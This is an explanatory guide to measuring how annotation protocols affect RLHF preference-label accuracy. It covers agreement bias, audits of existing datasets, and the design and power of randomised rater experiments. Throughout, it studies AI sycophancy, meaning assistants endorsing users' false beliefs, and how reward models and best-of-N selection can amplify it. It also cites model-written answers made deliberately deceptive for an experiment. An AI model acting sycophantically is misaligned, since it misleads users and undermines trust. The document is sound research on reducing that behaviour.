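# How to measure whether annotation protocols make preference labels more accurate

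## Preference labels, agreement bias and the four places to measure it

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. A person reads a question and two model-written answers, and records which is better. The company fits a scoring model to many thousands of these records, then adjusts the assistant until its answers score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times its size.

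People who provide preference labels sometimes pick an answer because it agrees with the user, or with their own views, even when a more correct answer is available. An assistant trained on these labels may learn to tell users what they already believe. Several changes to how companies collect the labels might help, but better labels may not lead to a better assistant, so a test of any such change has to measure its effect at more than one stage between the labels and the assistant.

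### From a rater's choice to a trained assistant

A mixed pair is a pair of answers in which one endorses the user's stated view and the other corrects it. For example, suppose a user tells an assistant that you have to wait 24 hours before filing a missing person report, and asks for its thoughts. One answer agrees and gives a plausible reason, that most missing people turn up within a day. The other says there is no waiting period and that the user should call the police now. The user's belief is false, and is one of 266 misconceptions that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* to see which answers people prefer.

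A rater is a person, or a model used in place of one, who chooses the better answer. A preference label is the record of that choice. The labelling protocol is everything that governs how a company collects labels: who the raters are, what they see, what they are told to look for and what tools they have.

A reward model learns from the labels to give any answer a score. (Older papers call it a preference model.) The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

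$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 60 out of 100 raters choose the answer that endorses the 24-hour rule, the odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the endorsing answer higher than the correcting one by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. If a better protocol reduced the 60 to 30, the difference would become the logarithm of 30/70, about −0.85, and the correcting answer would score higher. Only the difference matters, because adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the probability.

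The formula has no term for truth. A preference label is a "situated record of comparative judgment" (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*), not a direct measurement of quality. The scores therefore reflect whatever influenced the raters' choices.

In the last step, the reward model's scores shape the assistant's behaviour. The policy is the assistant model that developers train, or select answers from, to earn high reward. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which draws N answers from a policy and selects the one with the highest score. If the assistant endorses the 24-hour rule in one answer out of ten, and the reward model scores every endorsing answer above every correcting one, best-of-N selects an endorsing answer whenever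 at least one is drawn. With N = 16, the chance of that is 1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or about 81%, compared with 10% for a single answer.

That behaviour is sycophancy, in which an assistant endorses a user's view when the view calls for correction. An assistant that would give the 24-hour rule to anybody, including a user who had stated no view, is ignorant rather than sycophantic, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) excludes such failures from its definition.

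### Two sources of agreement bias

Agreement bias is a rater's tendency to choose an answer because it agrees with the user or with the rater, beyond what its correctness warrants. A rater who knows that the police take reports at once may still choose the answer that endorses the user's belief in the 24-hour rule, because it sounds kinder or spares the user some embarrassment. Another rater may choose the same answer without considering the user's feelings, because she believes in the rule herself, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement.

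The two raters give the same labels on the missing-person question, but different labels when the user is right and the rater is wrong. In that case, the rater's own belief draws them toward the answer that contradicts the user, so a bias toward answers the rater agrees with appears in the data as disagreement with the user.

| User's stated view | Rater's own belief | Favouring the user's view leads to | Favouring one's own view leads to |
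|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | the wrong answer | the wrong answer |
| Wrong | Right | the wrong answer | the correct answer |
| Right | Wrong | the correct answer | the wrong answer |
| Right | Right | the correct answer | the correct answer |

There is good evidence that raters' own views affect their ratings, at least in politics. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 people in the United States for their positions on contested issues, then had them rate AI answers to questions that other people had posted on Reddit. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval averaged about 0.75 when the answer argued the rater's own side and less than 0.5 when it argued the other. The effect has limits, since an answer that gave one paragraph to each side still scored 0.68 or 0.69. The study makes it likely that raters also favor answers that match their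 own beliefs when they compare two answers to a factual question. It doesn't show how large that bias would be, because its questions were about values and raters scored one answer at a time.

Adding raters per pair cancels out independent slips but not a misconception that most of the raters share, which a majority vote can even entrench. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report a Google DeepMind fact-checking study in *Human-AI Complementarity* in which individual raters judged 75.1% of sentences correctly, and taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised this to 80.6%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk similarly argue that if stress or fatigue keeps pushing raters' judgments in one direction, averaging won't remove the effect.

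### When agreement is the right answer

Users are often right, so a fall in how often raters choose the answer that endorses the user's view is not necessarily an improvement. For example, if a user says that you can report a missing person immediately, the correct answer agrees, and a rater who prefers an answer that "corrects" the user has made a mistake.

An example with invented figures shows how counting endorsements can mislead. Suppose there are 200 mixed pairs, and the user is wrong in half of them. Under the old protocol, raters choose the endorsing answer in 40 of the 100 pairs where the user is wrong and in 90 of the 100 where the user is right, so 60 + 90 = 150 labels are correct, or 75%. A new protocol urges raters to be tough, and the endorsements fall to 20 and 60. Correct labels drop to 80 + 60 = 140, or 70%, even though raters now endorse the user in 80 pairs instead of 130.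 Accuracy drops because raters now reject the endorsing answer in 40 of the pairs where the user is right, up from 10, which outweighs the improvement where the user is wrong.

Researchers who measure sycophancy in finished assistants face the same problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) first establish whether each user claim is valid, and count agreement as a failure only when it is not. They count a strong challenge to a valid claim as a different kind of fault. SycEval, a benchmark that challenges a model's answers, separates cases where the model gives up a correct answer from those where it gives up a wrong one. Giving up a wrong answer is "not clearly an error", as Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) put it in *Don't Blame The Preferences*.

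What a user says can be evidence, as the discussion of measurement in *BASIL* (2025) brings out. If the user mentions that she works as a police dispatcher, a rater who knows nothing about waiting periods has some reason to believe what she says about them. So a rater whose choices shift with the user's opinion is not always being irrational. A test of accuracy therefore needs known-answer items, which are prompts with a pair of answers where it is established which is correct. These should include both false-belief items, in which the user's stated belief is wrong, and true-belief items, in which it is right.

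### The protocols and what each could reach

Another protocol hides the user's opinion by showing the rater a neutral question ("How long do you have to wait before reporting someone missing?") in place of the user's assertion. This is meant to reduce favouritism toward the user's view, and it does nothing about the rater's own belief. It may work only partly, because an answer that opens with "You're right that…" reveals the user's opinion. It also withholds informed opinions, such as a dispatcher's, along with a layman's guesses.

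*Telling raters to reward honest disagreement.* The instructions tell raters to prefer a correct answer even if it contradicts the user. Many protocols underspecify the criteria for judging answers, according to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), so there is room for such a change. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For that evaluation, they also told raters that an answer to a question with a false premise should "refute the premise". They didn't test the change in an experiment, so their work gives no estimate of the wording's effect.

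Such an instruction could help with a rater who knows the truth but prefers the kinder answer. It probably wouldn't help with one who believes in the 24-hour rule, since she would consider the answer that endorses it honest. Even a model acting as rater may not follow the instruction as intended. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to choices that Google's Gemma model made under Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

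*Using raters other than the prompt's author* mainly addresses self-agreement. When authors rate answers to their own prompts, every false-belief item has a rater who holds the false belief, and both sources of bias push the label in the same direction. An outside rater is only as likely to hold the belief as people in general. If a third of the rater pool believes in the 24-hour rule, believers supply a third of the labels on that item instead of all of them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture for this reason that having authors rate their own prompts makes reward models and assistants more sycophantic, but they have not tested it. The protocol helps least with misconceptions that nearly everyone shares. It might also weaken the influence of the user's view, because an outsider has no pride at stake, but that depends on the instructions. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, were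 asked to choose as if they had written the request themselves, which invites them to take the user's side.

Existing practice varies in who writes the prompts. Customers wrote about 80% of the prompts on which Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model, and the raters wrote the rest.

*Giving raters sources or tools.* Raters get search results, quoted evidence or an AI assistant that checks facts. This is the most direct way to address self-agreement, because it can change what the rater believes. In the study by Jain and colleagues, showing raters search results and selected evidence made their trust more appropriate, while adding the AI's own verdict and confidence made them rely too much on the AI. Their raters judged whether single sentences were accurate, and those without AI help could already search the web, so the benefit could be quite different for a rater who chooses between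 two whole answers with no internet access. Sources do little to reduce favouritism toward the user, because a rater can read the police guidance, accept it, and still prefer the gentler answer.

### The four measurements

*Label accuracy on known-answer items.* Raters label false-belief and true-belief items under each protocol, and the researcher counts how often they choose the correct answer. This shows whether the labels became more accurate, but not why. Raters may have stopped deferring to the user, learned the fact from a source, or taken more time.

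*The effect of opinions.* The researcher keeps the question and both answers fixed and changes only the user's stated opinion. The resulting change in raters' choices is the stated-opinion shift. The researcher also asks raters what they believe. The own-belief effect is the difference in choices between raters who hold the belief at issue and raters who do not. Together, these measures can distinguish the two sources of bias, which an accuracy score cannot do. Accuracy must still be measured, since a protocol could reduce the stated-opinion shift to zero by making raters choose at random.

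Training a separate reward model on each protocol's labels shows whether the difference between protocols carries over to the trained models, and whether it extends to prompts that no rater saw. It can be measured by the reward gap, which is the average score of answers that agree with the user minus that of answers that correct the user on the same prompt. The gap should be negative when the user's belief is false and positive when it is true. Good labels do not guarantee this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset has many users who are right, its labels may favor agreement for sound reasons and still teach the model a general association between agreement and reward.

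*The assistant.* Finally, the researcher uses each reward model to train a policy, or to select a policy's answers by best-of-N, and measures how often the answers endorse false beliefs and how often they endorse true ones. The reward gap is not a substitute for this measurement, because its effect depends on what the policy already tends to write. For example, if the policy almost never endorses the 24-hour rule, a reward model that favours endorsement has very few endorsements to amplify.

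The assistant's sycophancy also needs measuring before preference training. Yang and colleagues tested three open models at each stage of training. After the models had been trained to imitate example answers, but before any preference labels were used, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of the scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. A sycophantic assistant is therefore weak evidence of bad labels. Better labels might still help, because, as Sharma and colleagues argue, training with a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should remove even sycophancy that was present at the start.

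## What existing datasets show, and how to run a controlled comparison of protocols

Most of the evidence about agreement bias comes from preference labels collected for other purposes. Researchers check whether raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. These audits can show that a bias exists and roughly how large it is, but not which protocol produces less of it, because datasets differ in too many other ways. Comparing protocols requires an experiment in which raters label the same pairs under each protocol.

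### Two audits of existing labels

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more empathetic and which better matched the user's beliefs. Each feature got a value of +1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer had more of it. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices:

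$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is the value of feature i, α<sub>i</sub> is its weight, and σ is the logistic function. If two answers differ only in feature i, the probability that raters prefer the one that has it is σ(α<sub>i</sub>), which is 50% for a feature that doesn't matter.

The fitted weights correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs left out of the regression, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, such as from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances.

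The regression controls for truthfulness only as well as GPT-4 could judge it. Users are often right, so an answer that matches their beliefs is more likely than average to be true. Where GPT-4 failed to recognize a true answer, the regression may have attributed the raters' preference for truth to a preference for agreement. The effect of agreement could therefore be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

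Bhattacharjee and colleagues reduced this problem by analyzing valid and invalid user claims separately. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. The datasets were HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (a website where the public votes between answers from two models), and Community Alignment (for which raters in five countries chose among four answers). Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview judged whether each claim was valid and scored each answer's agreeableness from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (an explicit endorsement). The margin is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer scored higher, minus the percentage in which it scored lower.

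| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Number of comparisons | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |

Some of the difference between datasets comes from how often the two answers tie. With ties excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

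Much of this preference for agreement was reasonable. On valid factual claims, the margin was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF, +14.2 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. The datasets differed more on invalid moral claims, such as the claim that a negligent landlord deserves fake bad reviews. On those, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

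The researchers also found that preferred answers wrongly agreed with the user more often than rejected ones, but only by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. So raters who chose the more agreeable answer were sometimes just rejecting a needless correction.

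When judging whether an answer agreed inappropriately, the grading model matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 answers. In all 24 mismatches, the model flagged the answer and the majority did not. It also matched expert verdicts on 93% of another 99 examples. But these checks concern a yes-or-no judgment about one answer, whereas the margins depend on which of two answers is more agreeable. When the researchers repeated that comparison with two other grading models, any two of the three models agreed on only 54% to 61% of answer pairs. The margins stayed positive in all three datasets whichever model did the grading, so the direction of the overall result looks solid. The exact sizes are less certain, since the margin for HH-RLHF ranged from 7.1 to 10.6 points depending on the model.

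The negative figure for Community Alignment also doesn't hold for every kind of false claim. When the user made an invalid factual claim, the answers preferred by its raters in the United States were more agreeable by 10.1 points. That estimate is rough because the 375 comparisons behind it come from only about 125 choices among four answers.

The two audits have similar results on HH-RLHF, the only dataset they share, but interpret them differently. If ties count as half a win for each side, a margin of 10.6 points means that the more agreeable answer wins 55.3% of the time, which is within the range that Sharma and colleagues estimated for individual features. Sharma and colleagues conclude that human preferences probably contribute to sycophancy, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate.

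The results depend a lot on how one treats contested claims, where experts disagree. In HH-RLHF, the margin on these was +9.8 points for factual claims and +14.7 for moral ones. An answer that simply sides with the user on a contested question seems too agreeable, but there is no answer key for how much agreement is right. Known-answer items avoid this problem, though they leave out many questions on which people want an assistant's opinion.

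### Why the datasets can't stand in for protocols

On invalid moral claims, the margin in Chatbot Arena was almost 26 points higher than in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the protocol matters, since a visitor to Chatbot Arena may simply vote for the answer they like, while someone recruited for a study of values may judge more carefully. But the gap doesn't establish that Community Alignment has the better protocol, because the two datasets also used different raters, living in different countries, who saw different answers to different prompts.

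The prompts alone could produce a sizeable difference in margin between datasets. Suppose the raters for two datasets behave identically, with a margin of 15 points on valid claims and 5 points on invalid ones. If 80% of the claims are valid in the first dataset and 40% in the second, the overall margins are 13 and 9 points. The real datasets do differ in what users talk about. About 37% of Community Alignment examples include a claim about what the user is like as a person, compared with 10% in Chatbot Arena.

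A researcher can adjust for the mix of claims by analyzing each type separately, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with moral and factual claims. Adjusting for differences between the answers is much harder. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also be better written or come from a more capable model. A preference for good writing could then be mistaken for a preference for agreement.

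Protocols also tend to change several things at once. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a dataset in which three to five independent raters judged each pair. The instructions encouraged them to check facts on the internet but barred them from using language models. If these labels turned out to be more accurate than those from Chatbot Arena, nobody could tell whether to copy the fact-checking, the ban on language models, the number of raters or the use of raters who, unlike Arena users, had not written the prompts.

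### Finding suspect labels and removing inconsistent raters

A company that already has a large set of labels might prefer to clean them rather than collect new ones. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to find the labels most likely to be biased. It uses an influence function, which estimates how a reward model's errors on a small, trusted set of pairs would change if one of its training labels counted slightly more. A label is suspect if giving it more weight would increase those errors.

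The test of the method used 15,000 labels from HH-RLHF, with 4.17% of them, about 625, flipped to favour the more sycophantic answer. The trusted set had 171 pairs in which the preferred answer was helpful and objective. Given one flipped and one unaltered label picked at random, the method rates the flipped one as more suspect 71% of the time, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods.

That is better than chance, but reviewers would still have many labels to check. A detector about this good might flag 60% of the flipped labels and 30% of the others. That would be nearly 4,700 labels, of which only 375 (8%) had been flipped.

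Min and colleagues also tried the method on the original labels. For this check, the trusted set favoured concise answers, so the method tested for a bias toward long answers rather than toward agreement. People judged 47 of the 100 most suspect labels to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random 100. The random sample suggests that between 8% and 21% of the original labels are wrong, whatever the reason.

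Another option is to drop unreliable raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Some raters gave very different scores to prompts that meant the same thing. One gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. When the researchers left out the more inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the prompts.

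The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average, so the errors from inconsistent raters did not cancel out as random noise would. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

The study shows that a rule for excluding raters can change the results substantially. A researcher comparing protocols therefore has to choose that rule before seeing any labels and apply it to every group of raters. The study doesn't show that the new verdicts are more accurate, because there is no answer key for how harmful each prompt is, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

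### Setting up a randomised comparison

The simplest experiment compares one new protocol, such as an instruction to reward honest disagreement, with an ordinary one. The researcher first assembles a set of known-answer items, half false-belief and half true-belief, each with a fixed pair of answers. Two groups of raters, one for each protocol, label the same pairs. For each rater, the researcher shuffles the order of the pairs and which answer appears first, so that tiredness or a habit of picking the left-hand answer affects both groups equally.

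The researcher then recruits the raters, gives them any qualification test the job requires, and only afterwards assigns each rater to a protocol at random. It is better to randomize by rater than by label, because someone who has read an instruction to reward honest disagreement can't forget it when the next pair comes with the ordinary instructions.

One group, the control, works under plain instructions. If the new instructions are longer or come with training or higher pay, raters may do better just because they are more attentive. The plain instructions should therefore match the new ones in length, training and pay, and differ only in the sentences under test. For a protocol that gives raters sources, the main concern is time. Reading a police website takes a few minutes, and a rater who spends those minutes thinking might also improve. A third group, with extra time but no sources,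 would show whether an improvement comes from the sources or from the time.

The groups should also work during the same weeks and come from the same mix of contractors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that people who label data for the same contractor often share schedules, policies and exposure to upsetting material, any of which could shift their judgments together. If one contractor's staff used the old protocol in March and another's used the new one in June, we couldn't tell whether a difference in their labels came from the protocol or from working conditions. Randomly assigning raters to protocols within each contractor avoids this.

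Before collecting any labels, the researcher writes down the main outcome, the exclusion rules and the number of labels to collect. A natural main outcome is the percentage of labels that pick the correct answer, and the researcher also reports results for false-belief and true-belief items separately. The plan has to include small decisions too, because they can matter. For example, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which raters compared answers on a five-point scale that included "about the same". The researchers excluded 151 of 972 judgments for reasons such as failed attention checks, and tested their models only on the strong preferences because the slight ones were unreliable. These choices may be sensible, but a researcher who makes them after seeing the results can pick whichever version favours the new protocol.

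The analysis should count all raters under the protocol they were assigned, even if they ignored it. If a protocol asks raters to check sources, for example, and the researcher drops those who don't, the raters left in that group will be more diligent on average than the control group. Raters who quit partway cause a similar problem, so the researcher should report how many left each group.

Labels from one rater resemble each other, because some people are more careful or better informed than others. Labels on one item also resemble each other, because some misconceptions are more widespread. A standard analysis that allows for both is a logistic regression with separate terms for raters and items:

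$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct}_{ij})}{1-P(\text{correct}_{ij})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_i + u_i + v_j + w_j T_i$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater i labels item j correctly. T<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the rater works under the new protocol and 0 otherwise, so β<sub>1</sub> is the protocol's effect on a typical item. The term u<sub>i</sub> is how much better or worse than average the rater is, and v<sub>j</sub> is how easy the item is. The last term, w<sub>j</sub>, lets the protocol help more on some items than on others. A rise from 55% to 65% correct raises the log-odds by about 0.42.

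The last term is easy to forget. Access to sources may immediately correct annotators who believe the 24-hour rule, which any police website refutes, but not help with a misconception that many websites repeat. An experiment with thousands of labels on ten items would therefore provide good evidence about those items but little about others.

The protocol that uses raters other than the prompt's author needs a different setup. The researcher can't assign raters to protocols in the usual way, because this protocol specifies who the raters are.

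### Why agreement between raters is a poor outcome

Companies often judge label quality by how often raters agree, which requires no answer key. This works reasonably well when mistakes are random, but it can fail badly when many raters share a misconception.

Suppose each rater picks the correct answer on a false-belief item with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

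$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If only 30% of raters choose the correct label in a two-way comparison, two randomly chosen raters agree 58% of the time. If a better protocol raises that share to 50%, the labels become more accurate, but agreement falls to 50%. If the protocol raises the share to 70%, agreement returns to 58%.

A protocol can also raise agreement by pulling everybody toward the same source. In an experiment in *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts' annotations of transcripts matched a language model's 43.9% of the time when the experts worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they could see its suggestions. The researchers concluded that the experts had anchored on the model's output. This may improve the labels if the suggestions are good, but the rise in agreement would look much the same if they were bad. A test of an AI fact-checker as a labelling aid should therefore include some items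 on which the fact-checker is wrong.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a simple formula for the shared bias that averaging doesn't remove. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters whose condition raises their chance of preferring some answer by δ, the overall preference for that answer rises by f × δ. With illustrative values of f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting a million labels instead of a thousand would reduce the uncertainty around the estimate but leave the three-point error unchanged.

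Agreement is still worth recording, but not as the basis for choosing a protocol. If agreement rises while accuracy stays the same, for instance, raters may have started making the same mistakes as one another.

### How many labels and raters the comparison needs

Suppose raters pick the correct answer 55% of the time under plain instructions, and the researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to 65%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size if it is real, and at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference, in either direction, when there is none. If every label were independent, the number needed in each group would be

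$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[\,0.55\times0.45+0.65\times0.35\,\right]}{(0.65-0.55)^2} \approx 372.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% standard. The terms in square brackets measure the random variation in single labels under the two protocols. Because the rise is squared in the denominator, small improvements take many labels to detect. Detecting a rise from 55% to 60% takes about 1,530 labels in each group.

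Labels from the same rater are not independent, so the real requirement is higher. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in labels that comes from lasting differences between raters. If each rater provides m labels, the researcher multiplies the number of labels by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If each rater gives 20 labels and the correlation between labels from the same rater is 0.05, the number of labels needed in each group rises by a factor of 1.95, from 372 to about 726. Each group then needs 37 raters.

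Asking each rater for more labels helps less than one might expect. Existing datasets often rely heavily on each person. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), raters labelled an average of 75 examples each for the dataset HelpSteer2 and 225 each for MultiPref. Here is what the experiment would need at those rates, again with a correlation of 0.05:

| Labels per rater | Design effect | Labels per group | Raters per group |
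|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 372 | 372 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 726 | 37 |
| 75 | 4.70 | 1,750 | 24 |
| 225 | 12.20 | 4,540 | 21 |

Going from 20 to 225 labels per rater multiplies the total number of labels by six but reduces the number of raters needed in each group by only 16. The experiment needs at least 19 raters per group, however many labels each one provides, because it has to average over differences between people.

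The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters who work for the same contractor. In their example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within groups is 0.1, their labels provide about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. A small pilot study would give better estimates of both kinds of correlation.

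The calculation also treats the items as fixed. Suppose the protocol's benefit varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is plausible if sources answer some questions and not others. The chance of detecting a 10-point average rise falls from 80% to about 60% with 50 items, or to about 74% with 200. Spreading the labels over more items adds little work once the items exist, but writing and checking 200 items takes a lot of work.

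Two other choices increase the number of labels needed. In each group, 726 labels are enough to compare overall accuracy, but a researcher who wants separate conclusions about false-belief and true-belief items needs roughly that many for each type. Comparing several new protocols with the same control group also makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. With four new protocols, a common correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 1.25% for each comparison, which raises the requirement from 726 to about 1,030 labels per group.

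Random slips in recording preferences make a real improvement look smaller. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. That rate would be expected if each person had a settled preference but recorded the opposite one 20% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With that many slips, a protocol that made raters' settled judgments 10 percentage points more accurate would make their labels only 6 points more accurate. The comparisons were about how an assistant should use its memory of a user, and preferences on that may well be less stable than on factual questions. It would still be worth showing each rater a few items twice to measure how consistent their choices are.

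### Do people who write the prompts give more sycophantic labels?

Shapira and colleagues use the term "author-coupled labelling" for having people rate the answers to their own prompts. They conjecture that this makes reward models and assistants more sycophantic, because someone who writes a prompt based on a false belief holds that belief and would favour answers that agree with it.

The effect could be large enough to reverse which answer a reward model scores higher. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who believe in the 24-hour rule choose the answer that endorses it 80% of the time, and people who don't believe in it do so 30% of the time. When authors rate their own prompts, all of the labels come from believers, so the endorsing answer wins 80% of comparisons. If independent raters label the prompts instead and a third of them are believers, it wins about 47%. A reward model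 fitted to the authors' labels would score the endorsing answer above the correcting one by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. One fitted to the independent raters' labels would score it about 0.13 below.

No published experiment appears to have tested the conjecture by having authors and independent raters label the same pairs, but some related findings are consistent with it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people each had short conversations with a sycophantic AI system, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic system got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People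 seem to like agreement in their own conversations, but no outsiders judged the same conversations, so we don't know whether outsiders would have liked it less.

The large margin on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena also fits the conjecture, because people there vote on answers to their own questions. But the site's overall margin is a little smaller than HH-RLHF's, and its voters, prompts and answers differ from those of the other datasets in all the ways discussed above. *HelpSteer3-Preference* includes real users' prompts and labels from independent raters, but no labels from the users themselves.

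Research on emotions offers a better model for the experiment. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), people labelled the emotions in posts they had written, and then other people and language models labelled the same posts. Agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison doesn't carry over entirely, because writers are the best authority on what they felt but not on factual questions, such as whether the police make you wait 24 hours.

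To test the conjecture, a researcher could recruit people who hold a particular misconception and randomly assign half of them to write a prompt that states it. This half would then choose between an answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. The other half would choose between the same two answers to a prompt that someone else had written. Because both halves hold the belief, any difference in their choices comes from having written the prompt, perhaps because people dislike being corrected on their own words. A third group, who don't hold the belief, would rate the same pairs.

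The third group matters because Shapira and colleagues' explanation concerns belief, not authorship. If they are right, authors and fellow believers should give similar labels, and non-believers should choose the correcting answer much more often. Independent raters would then help only to the extent that they know better than the author, and a company could get the same benefit by letting authors look up the facts before they rate. If authors instead favour the endorsing answer more than fellow believers do, independent raters would help even with misconceptions that nearly everyone shares.

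## Scoring labels on questions with known answers

Labels are easy to score on questions with known answers. Building the test set is harder, because one built carelessly can make a protocol look much better than it is.

### Raters and 266 misconceptions

The closest thing to such a test so far is a 2023 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues had crowdworkers judge a mixed pair of answers for each of their 266 misconceptions. The agreeing answer was written to persuade, and the correcting one explained the user's mistake. Five people judged each pair, giving 1,330 labels. None of them was the user who held the misconception. The researchers told them not to check facts elsewhere and otherwise asked only which answer was better.

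The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. To grade difficulty, the researchers asked Claude 2, an Anthropic model, whether each claim was true, ranked the claims by the probability it assigned to "true", and divided the ranking into eight levels. The 24-hour rule is on level 3. Level 8, the hardest, includes the beliefs that it is dangerous to wake a sleepwalker and that the sun is yellow when viewed from space.

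These levels only roughly match how hard the claims are for people to judge. Claude 2 gave 76% of the claims less than a 1% chance of being true, so about six of the eight levels consist of claims it rated almost certainly false. Still, raters did worse at the higher levels, so the ranking partly reflects how convincing people find a misconception.

Sharma and colleagues also scored the majority verdict of the five raters on each pair. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of choosing the correct answer, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time. An overall score can hide this loss of accuracy on hard pairs, so it makes sense to report results by difficulty too.

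The experiment probably overstates how often sycophantic answers mislead raters in ordinary work. The researchers instructed a model to write deceptive answers, drew 4,096 samples and used a reward model to pick the best, but they did this only for the sycophantic answers. The user was also wrong every time, so a rater who always picked the correction, without judging either answer's accuracy, would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore can't show whether raters judged the answers well or simply liked corrections.

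### Building the test set

A simple way to get both false-belief and true-belief items is to write two prompts for every claim. For example, one user thinks you have to wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing, and the other thinks you can report it straight away. Both prompts use the same two answers, with only the opening words changed, so the answer that corrects one user agrees with the other. This keeps the subject matter equally hard for both kinds of item. Each rater should see only one version, since seeing both would reveal the test's purpose.

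The answer key has to be right. One researcher on the paper behind the 266 misconceptions checked the model-written ones using web search and GPT-4, but the paper warns that some may still be true. One item, "an exponential always grows faster than a polynomial function", is correct for any growing exponential once its input is large enough. If a random 5% of the key is wrong, a protocol that improves accuracy by 10 points will appear to improve it by 9. The distortion is worse if the errors are in obscure claims, because raters who look up the facts will have their correct answers marked wrong.

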